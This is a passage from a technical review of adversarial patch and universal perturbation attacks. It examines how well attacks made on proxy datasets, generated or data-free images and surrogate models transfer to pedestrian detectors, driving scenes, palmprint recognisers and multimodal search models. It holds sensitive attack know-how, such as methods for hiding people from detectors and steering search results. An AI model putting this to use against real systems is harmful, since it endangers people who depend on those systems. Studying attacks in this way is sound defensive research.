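| COCO | 67.8 / 16.9 | 54.5 / 21.4 | 63.9 / 25.1 | 60.3 / 26.8 |
| Internet | 85.8 / 3.9 | 67.2 / 8.0 | 82.1 / 6.7 | 79.4 / 7.2 |

Wang's patch was 11.3 points less successful on COCO than on INRIA. Without a patch made on COCO for comparison, we can't tell how much of that drop came from the difference between the datasets and how much from COCO's difficulty. The results on the internet pictures are ambiguous for the same reason. All four patches did better on them than on INRIA, but the pictures may have been easier. A patch made on them might have done better still, so the improvement doesn't show that INRIA was an ideal proxy.

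The MPII results also call for caution because they conflict. In Lin's experiment, patches made on INRIA by Lin's and Hu's methods were stronger on MPII than on INRIA, but in Wang's, patches made by the same two methods were weaker on MPII, apparently against the same detector. The two teams used different samples of MPII and different image sizes, and either difference could have made one dataset look harder than the other. Comparing two patches on the same test images is less affected by this problem.

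T-SEA's success rate fell by 2.3 points on COCO, much less than the other three patches' rates did. But the detector's average precision rose by 9.2 points, from 12.2 to 21.4, which suggests that the attack became much weaker. Wang's patch transferred best by average precision, with a rise of 7.7 points.

False boxes are the likely explanation. A success rate of 56.8% means that the detector still found 43.2% of the people in INRIA. If it had drawn no false boxes, its average precision would have been at least about 43%, but it was 12.2%. Its precision therefore averaged at most about 28% (12.2 divided by 43.2) over the range of recall it reached. The corresponding limit for COCO is 47%. So T-SEA hid almost as large a share of the people in COCO as in INRIA, but the detector seems to have drawn fewer false boxes on COCO, or to have been less confident in them. This assumes that success rate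 and average precision count the same boxes as correct.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such boxes arise, with the example of a T-SEA patch. The detector broke one person into several small boxes, none of which overlapped the true box enough to count. The mAP fell almost to zero although no person had gone entirely unnoticed. The success rate is therefore more relevant than mAP for someone who wants to stay unseen. But it has a similar flaw, because it counts a person as hidden even when the detector has drawn a box of the wrong size.

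Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the same swap on YOLOv2 in *DePatch*. During optimisation, they repeatedly erased random blocks of the patch so that each part would work without the others. They tested the patch on INRIA and on 2,693 COCO pictures containing people, pasting it onto every person. The table gives the average precision that remained; clean images score about 100.

| Patch | Made on | Tested on INRIA | Tested on COCO |
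|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 96.23 | 89.18 |
| DePatch | INRIA | 17.75 | 30.37 |
| Thys and colleagues' patch | INRIA | 18.55 | 38.15 |
| T-SEA | INRIA | 20.21 | 47.31 |
| Wu and colleagues' patch | Modified COCO | 57.11 | 64.73 |

Random noise did more harm on COCO than on INRIA. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the many incomplete figures in COCO, and conclude that INRIA may be better suited to research on hiding people. Their argument is about the test images, and doesn't show that patches designed on INRIA are stronger.

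The three patches made on INRIA were within 2.5 points of one another on that dataset but up to 17 points apart on COCO. COCO was equally difficult for all of them, so at least part of the loss must come from the patches themselves. Relative to random noise on each dataset, DePatch kept 75% of its effect and T-SEA kept 55%. The size of the loss depends on how the attacker optimises the patch as well as on the pictures.

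In the last row, the patch made on COCO seems worse even on COCO, possibly because Cheng and colleagues copied it from the published paper instead of making a new one. In Wu's tests on COCO, the patch made for YOLOv2 lowered that detector's average precision from 63.6 to 10.7, leaving 17% of the original score, compared with 65% in Cheng's test. When Cheng and colleagues added random rotation, noise and changes of lighting, the order of the two datasets reversed for this patch, with scores of 76.63 on INRIA and 65.17 on COCO.

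The 17% is the closest figure to a baseline for COCO. DePatch, made on INRIA, left about 30% of the score. The difference between the two figures is not a reliable estimate of how much is lost by changing datasets, because the two teams defined the true boxes differently and may have used different patch sizes.

Wu and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction. They optimised patches on 10,000 COCO pictures of people and tested them on VOC and INRIA with two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. The patches greatly reduced the detection of people in both collections. Again, the researchers made no patches on VOC or INRIA for comparison, so it is unclear how much effectiveness was lost by using COCO.

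Their printed posters are closer to a real attack, where the attacker has a public dataset and wants to fool a new camera. They made one YOLOv2 patch on COCO and another on INRIA, and photographed each 60 times at 15 locations. The COCO patch did best of all their posters by average precision. The INRIA patch had what they call impressive success rates on YOLOv2, but did less well on other detectors. Both datasets evidently worked as proxies for the new photographs. We can't tell how much effectiveness was lost by using them, since nobody made a patch from pictures of those 15 places.

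In a more recent study, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report results on both INRIA and COCO for TriPatch, a patch that attacks a detector's confidence, the position of its boxes and its removal of duplicate boxes at once. These results can't be used to measure the gap between the datasets, because the paper doesn't specify which dataset the patches were made on. If they made separate patches for INRIA and COCO, they never substituted one dataset for the other.

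They also write that their attacks generally worked better on INRIA, but their scores show the opposite. When they tested each patch on the detector it was made for, mAP was lower on COCO for all eight detectors, averaging 3.8 compared with 10.4 on INRIA. Together with the disagreement over MPII, this is a good reason not to treat COCO as harder in general.

### From pedestrians to roads

People usually appear smaller in pictures taken from a car, where a pedestrian fills only a small part of the frame. INRIA's test pictures average about 630 × 650 pixels, while those in the driving datasets that Cao and colleagues used range from 1,230 × 370 to 1,920 × 1,208. Cao and colleagues assumed that the attacker has INRIA and a single detector but no driving data. They made patches under that assumption and pasted them over the pedestrians in seven driving datasets.

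With a T-SEA patch made on YOLOv2, mAP averaged 52% of its clean-image value. It was 64% on KITTI but only 40% on BDD100K, although both datasets consist of pictures taken from cars. "Driving images" is therefore too broad a category to predict how well a patch will work.

None of this measures how much is lost by changing datasets, because Cao and colleagues' comparison has no patch made on driving images. The scores also seem to be averages over several detectors, most of which the patch was not made for, so they would include a loss from changing models too. *BadPart* swapped nuScenes and KITTI and included a patch made and tested on the same dataset. The loss from swapping was small, but the target models estimated distances instead of detecting people.

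Cao and colleagues propose a stricter measure of success because of the problem with fragmented boxes. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them, and an attack on a picture succeeds if it hides at least one person. By this measure, the T-SEA patch succeeded on 36% of pictures on average.

The new, stricter measure also makes datasets harder to compare, because a crowded picture gives the patch more chances to succeed. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, it succeeds on 20% of pictures with one person and 67% of pictures with five. In one of the paper's tests on BDD100K, with a patch made on YOLOv3, the new measure gave 64.4%, compared with 57.5% for the ordinary success rate. A difference in results between two driving datasets may therefore reflect how many people appear in each picture.

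Cao and colleagues also made their own patch. Half the time, they padded the INRIA picture to as much as 1,920 × 1,920 pixels, so that people took up less of the frame, as they do in driving pictures. Success with YOLOv2 rose from 36% to 48%. They had also changed the loss, so the padding may explain only part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that scale is part of the difference between INRIA and road scenes, and an attacker can imitate the scale of road scenes without any driving data.

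### Palmprints

Pictures of palms have a much more uniform layout. Before a palmprint recogniser identifies a person, a program finds the hand, aligns it and cuts out a standard square of the palm. In *CAAP*, this square is 128 × 128 pixels, and the patch is a cross in the middle that covers about 4% of the square. A small network adjusts the patch's position, size and brightness for each picture.

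The researchers made patches using Tongji, a dataset of 12,000 images of 600 palms, and tested them on IITD, which has 2,300 images of 460 palms. They also made patches using IITD itself, a baseline that most of the detector studies lack. The attacks were untargeted.

| Recogniser | Patch made on IITD | Patch made on Tongji | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 97.45% | 99.27% | −1.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.71% | 92.83% | −4.1 |
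| MobileNetV2 | 96.46% | 93.77% | 2.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 98.74% | 86.31% | 12.4 |
| CO3Net | 87.39% | 87.16% | 0.2 |
| CompNet | 92.98% | 69.51% | 23.5 |
| CCNet | 79.48% | 27.78% | 51.7 |
| Average | 91.60% | 79.52% | 12.1 |

The loss varies widely between the recognisers in this average. The first four, which are general-purpose networks, account for little of it. The other three were designed for palmprints, and two of them account for most of it. Perhaps they rely on finer details of the skin, which would differ more between two cameras, but the paper doesn't test this.

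The loss also depended on the patch's shape. A square patch of about the same area lost nothing on average, succeeding in 74.8% of cases when made on IITD and 76.0% when made on Tongji. But the square was the weaker attack even with the right data, especially on CCNet, where it succeeded in only 31.65% of cases. When both patches were made on Tongji, the cross lost its whole advantage on CCNet, and each shape succeeded in about 28% of cases.

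The cross made on Tongji succeeded in 98.5% of cases on Tongji, but its success rate was 19 points lower on IITD. The right baseline is the success rate of patches made on IITD, and the cross fell only 12.1 points short of that. The other 6.9 points arise because IITD was harder to attack.

Even the 12.1-point loss may not be purely a data gap. A recogniser trained to tell the people in Tongji apart has no classes for the people in IITD, so the researchers probably trained a separate copy of each network for each dataset, though they don't say so. In that case, the patch made on Tongji also had to work on new weights, and some of the loss is a model gap. CCNet's 51.7-point loss could come from either gap.

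### The losses side by side

In the table below, a positive loss means the attack did worse after the swap. Only Lin and colleagues' comparisons clearly isolate the data gap, as the earlier swap between VOC, ImageNet and Cityscapes did. The palmprint test has the right baseline but may also have changed the model.

| Made on → tested on | Model and measure | Loss in points | Compared with | Isolates the data gap? |
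|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPII → INRIA (Lin and colleagues) | YOLOv4-tiny, mAP | 7.1; Hu's method 13.4 | Patch made on INRIA | Yes |
| INRIA → MPII (Lin and colleagues) | YOLOv4-tiny, mAP | −3.7; Hu's method −7.4 | Patch made on MPII | Yes |
| Tongji → IITD (*CAAP*) | Seven recognisers, ASR | 12.1; square patch −1.2 | Patch made on IITD | Only if the weights stayed the same |
| INRIA → COCO (Wang and colleagues) | YOLOv4-tiny, ASR | 11.3; T-SEA 2.3 | Same patch on INRIA | No |
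| INRIA → COCO (Wang and colleagues) | YOLOv4-tiny, average precision | 7.7; T-SEA 9.2 | Same patch on INRIA | No |
| INRIA → COCO (Cheng and colleagues) | YOLOv2, average precision | 12.6; T-SEA 27.1 | Same patch on INRIA | No |
| COCO → VOC and INRIA (Wu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN, average precision | Unknown | No patch made on VOC or INRIA | No |
| INRIA → seven driving datasets (Cao and colleagues) | Several detectors, mAP | Unknown | No patch made on driving images | No |
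| INRIA and COCO (Yan and colleagues) | Eight detectors, mAP | Unknown | Source of the patches not specified | No |

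## Choosing, improving or replacing the proxy dataset

INRIA was a better source than MPII even for attacking MPII's own images, so an attacker may gain by comparing several datasets before choosing one. *A Two-Stage Data-Free Adversarial Patch Generation Framework* first ranks candidate datasets by average patch saliency (APS), then optimises the patch with DF-EoT, a modified version of EoT. "Data-free" here means that the attacker lacks the original data; the method still needs a proxy dataset.

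### Useful and similar are different properties

With a low-APS dataset, the framework raised the average targeted fooling ratio on VGG-19 from 42.71% to 78.34%. With a high-APS dataset, it raised the ratio on Inception-v1 from 62.57% to 84.33%.

These gains of 36 and 22 points are better evidence for the modified EoT than for APS. The attack on Inception-v1 started about 20 points higher, but the network changed along with the dataset, so the difference may be unrelated to the score. Zhang and colleagues found Inception-v1, also called GoogleNet, harder to steer than VGG19 with universal perturbations, which slightly favours APS. A proper test of APS would use a single network, make patches on many datasets and check whether the score predicts which patches work best.

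The gains don't show that the data gap shrank, either. DF-EoT might help just as much when the attacker has the target images.

An attacker without target images can compute APS only if it depends only on the candidate dataset and a model. Such a score can at best measure the dataset's usefulness, meaning how strong a patch it tends to produce, and not its similarity to the target images. In the margin model described earlier, a useful proxy leads to a large push Δ, while a similar proxy has margins distributed like those of the target images.

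A proxy dataset can closely resemble the target data without producing an effective patch. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a patch trained on pictures of horses hid horses less well than a plain gray square did. *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-Box Attack* (2022) makes a related assumption, that image datasets used to train surrogate models contain different proportions of useful data.

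### How many pictures are enough

Early attacks needed many images. The original algorithm for universal perturbations fooled GoogleNet slightly more than 30% of the time when it used 500 images, compared with 78.9% when it used the full training set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation adapts to the particular images it was made on.

To remedy this, they varied each picture during the optimisation by rotating it up to five degrees, cropping it at random and flipping it. This often left the main object unrecognisable, which did not matter because their loss needs no labels. With 64 ImageNet pictures, the untargeted fooling ratio was 96.0% on VGG16 and 94.9% on VGG19, only about 1.5 points below the results with the full training set. An older method had reached 52.0% and 60.0% with the same number of pictures. With 32 pictures, their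 method reached 93.5% on both networks.

A few dozen pictures can be enough, at least if the perturbation is untargeted and the pictures come from the same collection as the target images. Small sets from other collections are riskier. In the targeted attacks on VGG16, Places365 worked as well as ImageNet only at 1,000 pictures. An attacker with a poorly matched proxy therefore has reason to use more pictures.

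Two papers use only a single picture, but they solve a different problem. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, start from the picture they want to attack. They find the area the classifier is most sensitive to, then train a series of small networks, from coarse to fine, to fill it with a patch that blends into its surroundings. They made 1,000 patches for each of 100 ImageNet pictures. The patches fooled the classifier they were made for 99.58% of the time, and people noticed them in 37% of pictures, compared with 94% for the kind of patch Brown and colleagues made.

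*Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) takes the same approach, on the grounds that privacy rules often put sensitive data out of reach. But its attacker still needs one particular picture. We can't tell from either success rate how a patch made on one unrelated picture would do on thousands of others.

Small samples can also be used to train a surrogate model. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trained surrogates on tens of images and used them to make a separate perturbation for each picture. Zhang and colleagues report that the best version cut the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers to 31.2%, compared with 36.2% for a surrogate trained on the full dataset.

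They then showed that an attack of this strength worked without the pictures or the surrogate. Adding one fixed checkerboard to every test picture, with no optimisation, reduced average accuracy to 25.3%. Uniform noise reduced it only to 67.3%, so most of the drop came from the regular pattern. The comparison allowed changes of up to a tenth of the full brightness range, about two and a half times the usual limit for universal perturbations. It provides little evidence about fainter patterns or about forcing a chosen label.

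### What more examples can't fix

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team, measured the effect of poor proxies much more systematically in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. They attacked models such as ImageBind, which convert pictures, text and sound into vectors in one shared space, so that a picture of an elephant lies near the words "a photo of an elephant". Their attack, PTA, adds a faint perturbation to one picture so that searches for a chosen concept return it.

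The attacker knows the concept but not the exact words users will type. PTA therefore collects many proxy texts about that concept and moves the picture's vector towards all of them at once. It can also use proxy pictures to keep the result close to ordinary pictures and so avoid detection. The proxies mostly stand in for unknown texts, and the perturbation covers the whole picture, so the results apply to adversarial patches only by analogy.

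The analogy is useful because the mathematics is simple. PTA in effect aims at the average of the proxy vectors, while the best aim would be the average μ of all the vectors that users' queries might produce. Let V be the variance of the proxy vectors, N their number, z̄ their average and b the difference between μ and the average of the source they come from. The expected squared error is then

E‖z̄ − μ‖² = V/N + ‖b‖²

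Suppose V is 0.4 and ‖b‖² is 0.05. The error is then 0.45 with one proxy and 0.07 with 20. Even a million proxies wouldn't bring it below 0.05, because adding examples reduces only the error due to chance, and the remaining 0.05 comes from drawing them from the wrong source.

In one test on ImageBind, the researchers varied the number of proxy texts. They also made the proxies match the queries less closely, either by taking all the proxy texts from a narrow context, such as captions that mention both an elephant and a forest, or by testing only on the queries furthest from the proxies. The table shows how often the doctored picture came first in the search results.

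| Proxy texts | Ordinary match | Narrow context | Distant queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.53% | 6.41% | 3.92% |
| 5 | 33.12% | 28.47% | 19.76% |
| 10 | 50.53% | 45.12% | 32.41% |
| 20 | 67.34% | 62.28% | 46.83% |

The number of proxy pictures also rose, from 1 to 50, but the study's settings give them no weight in this test, which had no detector to avoid. Texts from a narrow context kept 75% of the normal success rate with one text and 92% with 20. For distant queries, the share rose from 46% to 70%. The researchers say that performance levels off as the formula predicts, but success was still rising steeply at 20 texts, so this table doesn't show where the limit is.

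Variety mattered more than a good match. With the number of proxies fixed, the success rate rose from about 1% when each text was only the keyword to about 55% when the texts were full captions. In another test, where a cluster of unsuitable texts contaminated the pool, choosing proxies at random gave a success rate of 2.43%. Removing duplicates and outliers and then picking one text from each region of the pool raised it to 41.32%.

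For classification, the same change from bare keywords to richer texts brought only a small gain, from 42% to 48%. This is probably because the possible descriptions of a class are more alike than the possible search queries, so a few proxies already cover them. This fits the weak effect of variety on universal perturbations, where using only pictures of quilts worked nearly as well on VGG16 as using pictures of all kinds.

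The study also took proxies from another dataset and reported the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to confirm that the data had changed:

| Task | Source of proxies | MMD | PTA's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on COCO | COCO | 0.01 | 55.78% |
| Search on COCO | Flickr30k | 0.07 | 43.59% |
| Classification on ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.02 | 99.48% |
| Classification on ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 0.17 | 99.74% |

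The larger shift did not weaken the attack, although the smaller one lowered its score by 12 points. Classification was so easy to attack that even a poor proxy worked, and the same ceiling effect hid the data gap in several patch experiments. In the search task, an older attack that targets a single text fell from 14.06% to 4.37%, so averaging over many proxies did make the swap less harmful.

### Generated pictures

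The PTA paper suggests generative models as one source of proxy images, though its own comparisons used existing datasets. Generative models are attractive because an attacker who has never seen a factory's inspection images can still describe conveyor belts and metal parts to an image generator and get thousands of pictures.

There is some evidence that generated pictures are good enough to train surrogate models. In *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-Box Attack*, an ordinary generative network imitated a proxy dataset, and surrogates trained on its output sometimes led to more successful attacks than those from DaST, an earlier method that needs no real data. The paper's explanation is that searching the whole space of possible images is inefficient on a limited training budget. These results are about training surrogates, though, and optimising a patch on generated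 pictures may be easier or harder.

The closest example for patches is the driving simulator that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used, but they did not compare their results with a patch made on the real target images. Lin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to shape the patch itself and used photographs as the background.

With an image generator, the attacker could match the subject of the target images, but probably not the camera, the compression or the usual arrangement of a scene. Lee and Kim compared COCO photographs with Stable Diffusion's output and found that clutter was the largest single component of the difference.

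### A patch made on a black background

An attacker can also do without photographs altogether. The method in *A data independent approach to generate adversarial patches*, called DiAP, starts with an untargeted patch on a completely black image I_z. It looks for the patch p that maximises

E_{l,t} [ log Π_i ‖ℒ_i(A(p, I_z, l, t))‖₂ ]

A, t and l mean the same as in Brown and colleagues' formula. ℒ_i is the output of the network's layer i, and Π_i multiplies the sizes of these outputs over all the chosen layers. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so doubling any layer's activations adds about 0.69 to the sum, however large they were before. This loss makes the activations as large as possible, so it doesn't need a clean picture for comparison, as the carpet-bombing patch does.

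The researchers tested DiAP on five ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures that all five classified correctly without a patch. They placed the patches at random positions and rotated them by up to 45 degrees. Patches covering 10% of the picture had an average success rate of over 90% against the classifiers they were made on. One of these patches made VGG-16 label 97.1% of the pictures "bubble". The patches consist largely of small circles, perhaps because a circle looks the same after any rotation.

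To produce targeted patches, a second stage pastes the finished untargeted patch onto the black image at a random size, angle and position, and uses the result as the background for a new patch. When the target was "toaster" and the patch covered 10% of the picture, about 80% of attacks on the known network succeeded. "Toaster" was easier than the eight other targets, for which the rate ranged from 47.35% to 78.56%.

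Plain black or random noise backgrounds worked far less well in this second stage. White pictures and noise had failed in the same way for targeted universal perturbations, so patches too seem to need a background with some structure that competes with the patch. A bad background can also be worse than a well-chosen artificial one, which is consistent with Labarbarie and colleagues' warning that the two data sources can't be too different.

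On a known network, a patch made from real ImageNet pictures by Brown and colleagues' method still beat DiAP. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, also notes that DiAP showed no advantage in the white-box tests. On networks that neither method had used, DiAP was slightly ahead, averaging 44.95% against 41.15% over the eight targets. The DiAP paper suggests that vague information about the training data may generalise better than exact examples, but a difference of under four points over eight targets is weak evidence for that.

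### Universal perturbations without photographs

Researchers have tried many more substitutes for photographs when making universal perturbations than when making patches. The first methods, Fast Feature Fool (2017) and its successor GD-UAP (2018), maximised activations much as DiAP does. AAA (2018) used class impressions, which are artificial pictures optimised until the classifier assigns them to a given class. They contain features the classifier recognises, but the attacker has to compute many of them, and they may fit that classifier too closely.

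Zhang and colleagues used jigsaw images as a substitute that is easier to obtain, since a program can draw them as needed. These images are smooth over small areas, like photographs, and mix coarse and fine patterns. Averaged over five networks, the untargeted fooling ratio was 84.1% with jigsaw images of varying fineness and 79.4% when the fineness was fixed.

Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm fell from 94.2% with ImageNet pictures to 84.1% without them. The drop was only 2.9 points on GoogleNet but 24.8 on ResNet152. The paper instead compares the 84.1% with the 82.5% that the original algorithm achieved with real pictures, and calls the two comparable.

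They also found that an attacker can partly correct a mismatch in image size without any data. A perturbation made for images of 224 × 224 pixels fooled VGG16 89.5% of the time at that size but only 54.1% at 168 × 168. Randomly resizing the perturbation during optimisation raised the rate at 168 × 168 to 64.3% but lowered the rate at 224 × 224 to 86.2%.

*TRM-UAP* (2023) kept the artificial images but increased their variety gradually and concentrated on the network's early layers, which respond to generic features. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) replaced most of the artificial images with the perturbation itself. They had noticed that a classifier gives different labels to different parts of a universal perturbation. For example, it labelled one perturbation "safe" as a whole, but pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and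 "slot".

Their method, PSP-UAP, repeats the following steps:

1. Add random noise to the current perturbation.
2. Cut out ten random regions and enlarge each to full size. These serve as the proxy pictures.
3. Make a copy of each one with the perturbation added, then rotate, rescale or shuffle both versions at random.
4. Measure how much the classifier's output differs between the two versions, and give more weight to the pictures for which it differs least.
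5. Adjust the perturbation to increase the activations in the network's convolutional layers, and clip it to the permitted strength.

The proxy images therefore become richer as the perturbation develops. Applying random transformations to these cut-out regions improved the attack, whereas applying them to plain noise made it worse, which suggests that the regions contain something worth varying.

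The table below gives untargeted fooling ratios on the network used to make the perturbation, averaged over the same five networks. AT-UAP-U is another data-free method, and SGA-UAP is a recent method that uses ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Proxy pictures | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GD-UAP | Random noise | 70.9% |
| AAA | Class impressions | 73.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Jigsaw images | 84.1% |
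| *TRM-UAP* | Artificial images | 86.4% |
| AT-UAP-U | Noise altered by an image-specific attack | 88.0% |
| PSP-UAP | Regions of the perturbation | 90.0% |
| SGA-UAP | ImageNet photographs | 95.9% |

The older figures are uncertain. For GD-UAP on VGG16, Zhang and colleagues listed 63.1%, but Lee and colleagues later listed 90.0%. The methods also differ in much more than the images they use. AT-UAP-U starts from noise and still outperforms training on jigsaw images.

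Lee and colleagues write that PSP-UAP even outperforms methods that use data. That is true of their averages for four of the five networks, but each average combines one result on the network the attacker had with four on networks the attacker did not have. Separating them changes the picture:

| Perturbation made on | Same network, SGA-UAP | Same network, PSP-UAP | Other four, SGA-UAP | Other four, PSP-UAP |
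|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.4% | 91.8% | 53.2% | 66.5% |
| VGG16 | 98.4% | 96.3% | 62.0% | 70.5% |
| VGG19 | 97.7% | 94.7% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| ResNet152 | 94.0% | 85.7% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| GoogleNet | 92.1% | 81.4% | 71.8% | 70.1% |

On the same network, the method that used photographs did better every time, by 2 to 11 points. PSP-UAP has the advantage when the attack is transferred to other networks, which its use of random transformations is meant to help with. PSP-UAP's algorithm would also have to be run on photographs to show how much they contribute.

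All the perturbations in these two tables cover the whole image and change each pixel by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Of the methods described here that use no photographs, only DiAP makes patches.

These methods also depend on data more than the term "data-free" suggests. A trained classifier's weights contain a good deal of information about its training pictures, which is how DiAP could produce patches resembling toasters and bananas without using pictures of either. Lee and colleagues also chose their method's settings using ImageNet training pictures. The success rates for all these optimised patterns come from ImageNet classifiers tested on ImageNet pictures, so the weights contained information about the same kind of image as the test pictures. The outsider attacking a factory's cameras through a public detector would be relying on weights learned from everyday photographs, and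 a patch made without pictures might have the same mismatch with the factory's images as one made on COCO.

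## When the model is unknown as well

An attacker who doesn't know the target model has to make the patch on a surrogate, which usually weakens the patch far more than using proxy images does. The size of this loss depends on which surrogate the attacker picks and which of its layers the attack disturbs.

### From ResNet-50 to ResNet-18

Labarbarie and colleagues made their carpet-bombing patch on ResNet-50 and tested it on ResNet-18, a smaller model from the same family. Both classifiers were trained on ImageNet. The researchers used 40,000 ImageNet images to make the patch and 10,000 others to test it, so the model changed but the dataset did not. They also used the same feature loss to make a faint perturbation of the whole image. The table shows the accuracy that remained after these attacks.

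| Attack made on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.06% | 70.14% |
| Patch | 0.69% | 62.99% |
| Faint perturbation | 16.13% | 33.19% |

The patch lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 75.4 points and ResNet-18's by only 7.2, so less than a tenth of its effect carried over. Some of that smaller drop may come from the patch covering a corner of the image. The perturbation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy less than the patch did, but 62% of its effect carried over to ResNet-18.

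The paper doesn't include a patch made on ResNet-18, which we would need to measure the model gap exactly. If such a patch had worked as well as the one for ResNet-50, the gap would be about 62 points. When the researchers kept ResNet-50 and changed the pictures instead, the patch was just as effective.

They looked for the cause in the features of the last block of layers. For each of 1,000 pictures, they listed the fifty feature maps that the attack changed most. The patch repeatedly changed the same maps. Only about 13% of all maps appeared on any list, and 4.5% appeared for at least half of the pictures. With the faint perturbation, almost every map appeared on some list, but only 0.7% appeared for at least half of the pictures. The patch also changed the features about eight times as strongly as the perturbation did.

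The choice of maps doesn't seem to explain the difference in transfer between the perturbation and the old patch. A new patch that targeted only the maps the perturbation usually disturbed had about ten times the old patch's effect on those maps, but did no more harm to ResNet-18.

Labarbarie and colleagues suggest that the location of the damage might matter. In ResNet-50, the patch mainly changed features near it, and in ResNet-18 this local effect almost disappeared. The perturbation changed features across the whole picture, including those of the object. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a patch needs extreme feature values to defeat a ResNet. If another network responds less strongly to the patch, the attack may fail completely.

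### A patch that faded during training

A surrogate can differ from its target just because someone has trained the target further. Labarbarie and colleagues made a patch for Darknet-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, then trained the network on PASCAL VOC to turn it into the detector YOLOv2. They saved a copy every 300 training steps and measured how much the original patch disturbed each copy's features.

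The disturbance shrank quickly, and after 600 steps the patch no longer disturbed the same features most. The researchers could still make a working patch for each copy, so the network hadn't become robust; the old patch was fitted to weights that had since changed. They measured the change in features, not the number of missed objects, so we don't know exactly when the patch would have stopped fooling a detector.

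### Moving a whole cloud of features

In 2024, Labarbarie and colleagues designed a targeted patch that depends less on one network. The patch of Brown and colleagues pushes pictures across the surrogate's decision boundary for the chosen class, but that boundary may lie elsewhere in another network. A patch can instead pull the features of patched pictures towards those of one real picture of the class, but its success then depends heavily on which picture is used. Three randomly chosen pictures of an Australian terrier, each used with the same surrogate, gave average success rates of 1.7%, 8.3% and 0.1% on other networks.

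Their own method uses many pictures of the class and treats their features as a cloud of points:

1. Run the surrogate's encoder on real pictures of the chosen class and keep the feature vectors.
2. Insert the patch into a batch of 50 other pictures and compute their feature vectors.
3. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, which is the cost of the cheapest pairing of their points.
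4. Adjust the patch to reduce that distance, and repeat with new pictures.

A second version, called sliced, avoids the search for the best pairing. It projects both clouds onto 500 random directions, because along a single line the best pairing matches the points in order. Suppose the patched pictures lie at 1, 4 and 2 on one line and the real ones at 6, 3 and 5. Matching them in order gives the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 4 and 6. Their squared differences are 4, 9 and 4, which average about 5.7.

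The researchers made patches for nine classes, using one of ten surrogate networks at a time, and tested them on other networks. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide and lay beside the main object. All the images came from ImageNet, so there was no gap between the design and test data. The table gives average targeted success rates on the other networks.

| Surrogate family | Brown and colleagues' patch | Optimal transport, exact | Optimal transport, sliced |
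|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional networks | 10.22% | 11.90% | 7.60% |
| EfficientNet | 15.46% | 15.24% | 10.13% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.59% | 9.82% | 10.76% |
| DeiT | 3.37% | 16.32% | 15.01% |
| Swin | 2.12% | 21.14% | 22.56% |

The best success rate for optimal transport was 22.56%, compared with 15.46% for the older patch. A control patch, which was a picture of a real object of the chosen class, succeeded 1.39% of the time. But optimal transport had little or no advantage when the surrogate was EfficientNet or one of the older networks. Its gain came from surrogates in the Swin family of transformers, where the older method produced patches that hardly worked on other models.

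Both averages include other members of the surrogate's own family, which are easier to fool. The best Swin patches succeeded 45.3% of the time on other Swin models but 8.9% on EfficientNets. Without the surrogate's own family, the averages fall to 18.0% for optimal transport and 12.6% for the older patch.

A further test traces part of the model gap to the classifier's final layer. The researchers kept the encoder of a Swin model but trained a new final layer on the same ImageNet pictures, and the new classifier was as accurate as the old one. Patches of the older kind, optimised on the old classifier's output, lost almost half of their success on the new one, while the optimal-transport patches lost almost none. The older kind had evidently fitted details of the original final layer.

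Patches made on up to four older convolutional surrogates at once were hardly better against Swin and ConvNeXt than patches made on one, probably because the four were so similar.

The patches also worked when printed. In videos of a banana, a cup and a keyboard, the exact version made classifiers output "bird house" in 29.3% of cases and the sliced version in 23.4%. The single-picture method reached 9.3%, and all other methods stayed below 2%.

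The method needs more data than the older patch because it requires pictures of the chosen class, and it succeeded more often with more of them. Labarbarie and colleagues call this a practical limitation, but note that the attacker can use the surrogate's training pictures. This works only if those pictures include the chosen class.

### Changing the pictures and the model together

The clearest comparison of the two gaps comes from attacks that perturb the whole image. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained a generator on proxy pictures. The generator is a network that returns a faintly altered version of any picture it is given, and the attacker later feeds it each target picture.

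The loss trains the generator to widen the difference between the surrogate's logits for the altered picture and those for the clean one. With paintings as the proxy and ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the fooling ratio on VGG-16 was 87.0% with this loss and 79.2% with ordinary cross-entropy.

The researchers trained generators on ImageNet, on about 80,000 paintings and on about 50,000 pages of comics. All the surrogates were ImageNet classifiers. These are the untargeted fooling ratios on ImageNet pictures, with changes of at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255:

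| Generator trained on | Target ResNet-152, surrogate ResNet-152 | Target ResNet-152, surrogate VGG-16 | Target VGG-16, surrogate VGG-16 | Target VGG-16, surrogate ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.0% | 52.6% | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Paintings | 98.0% | 47.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% |
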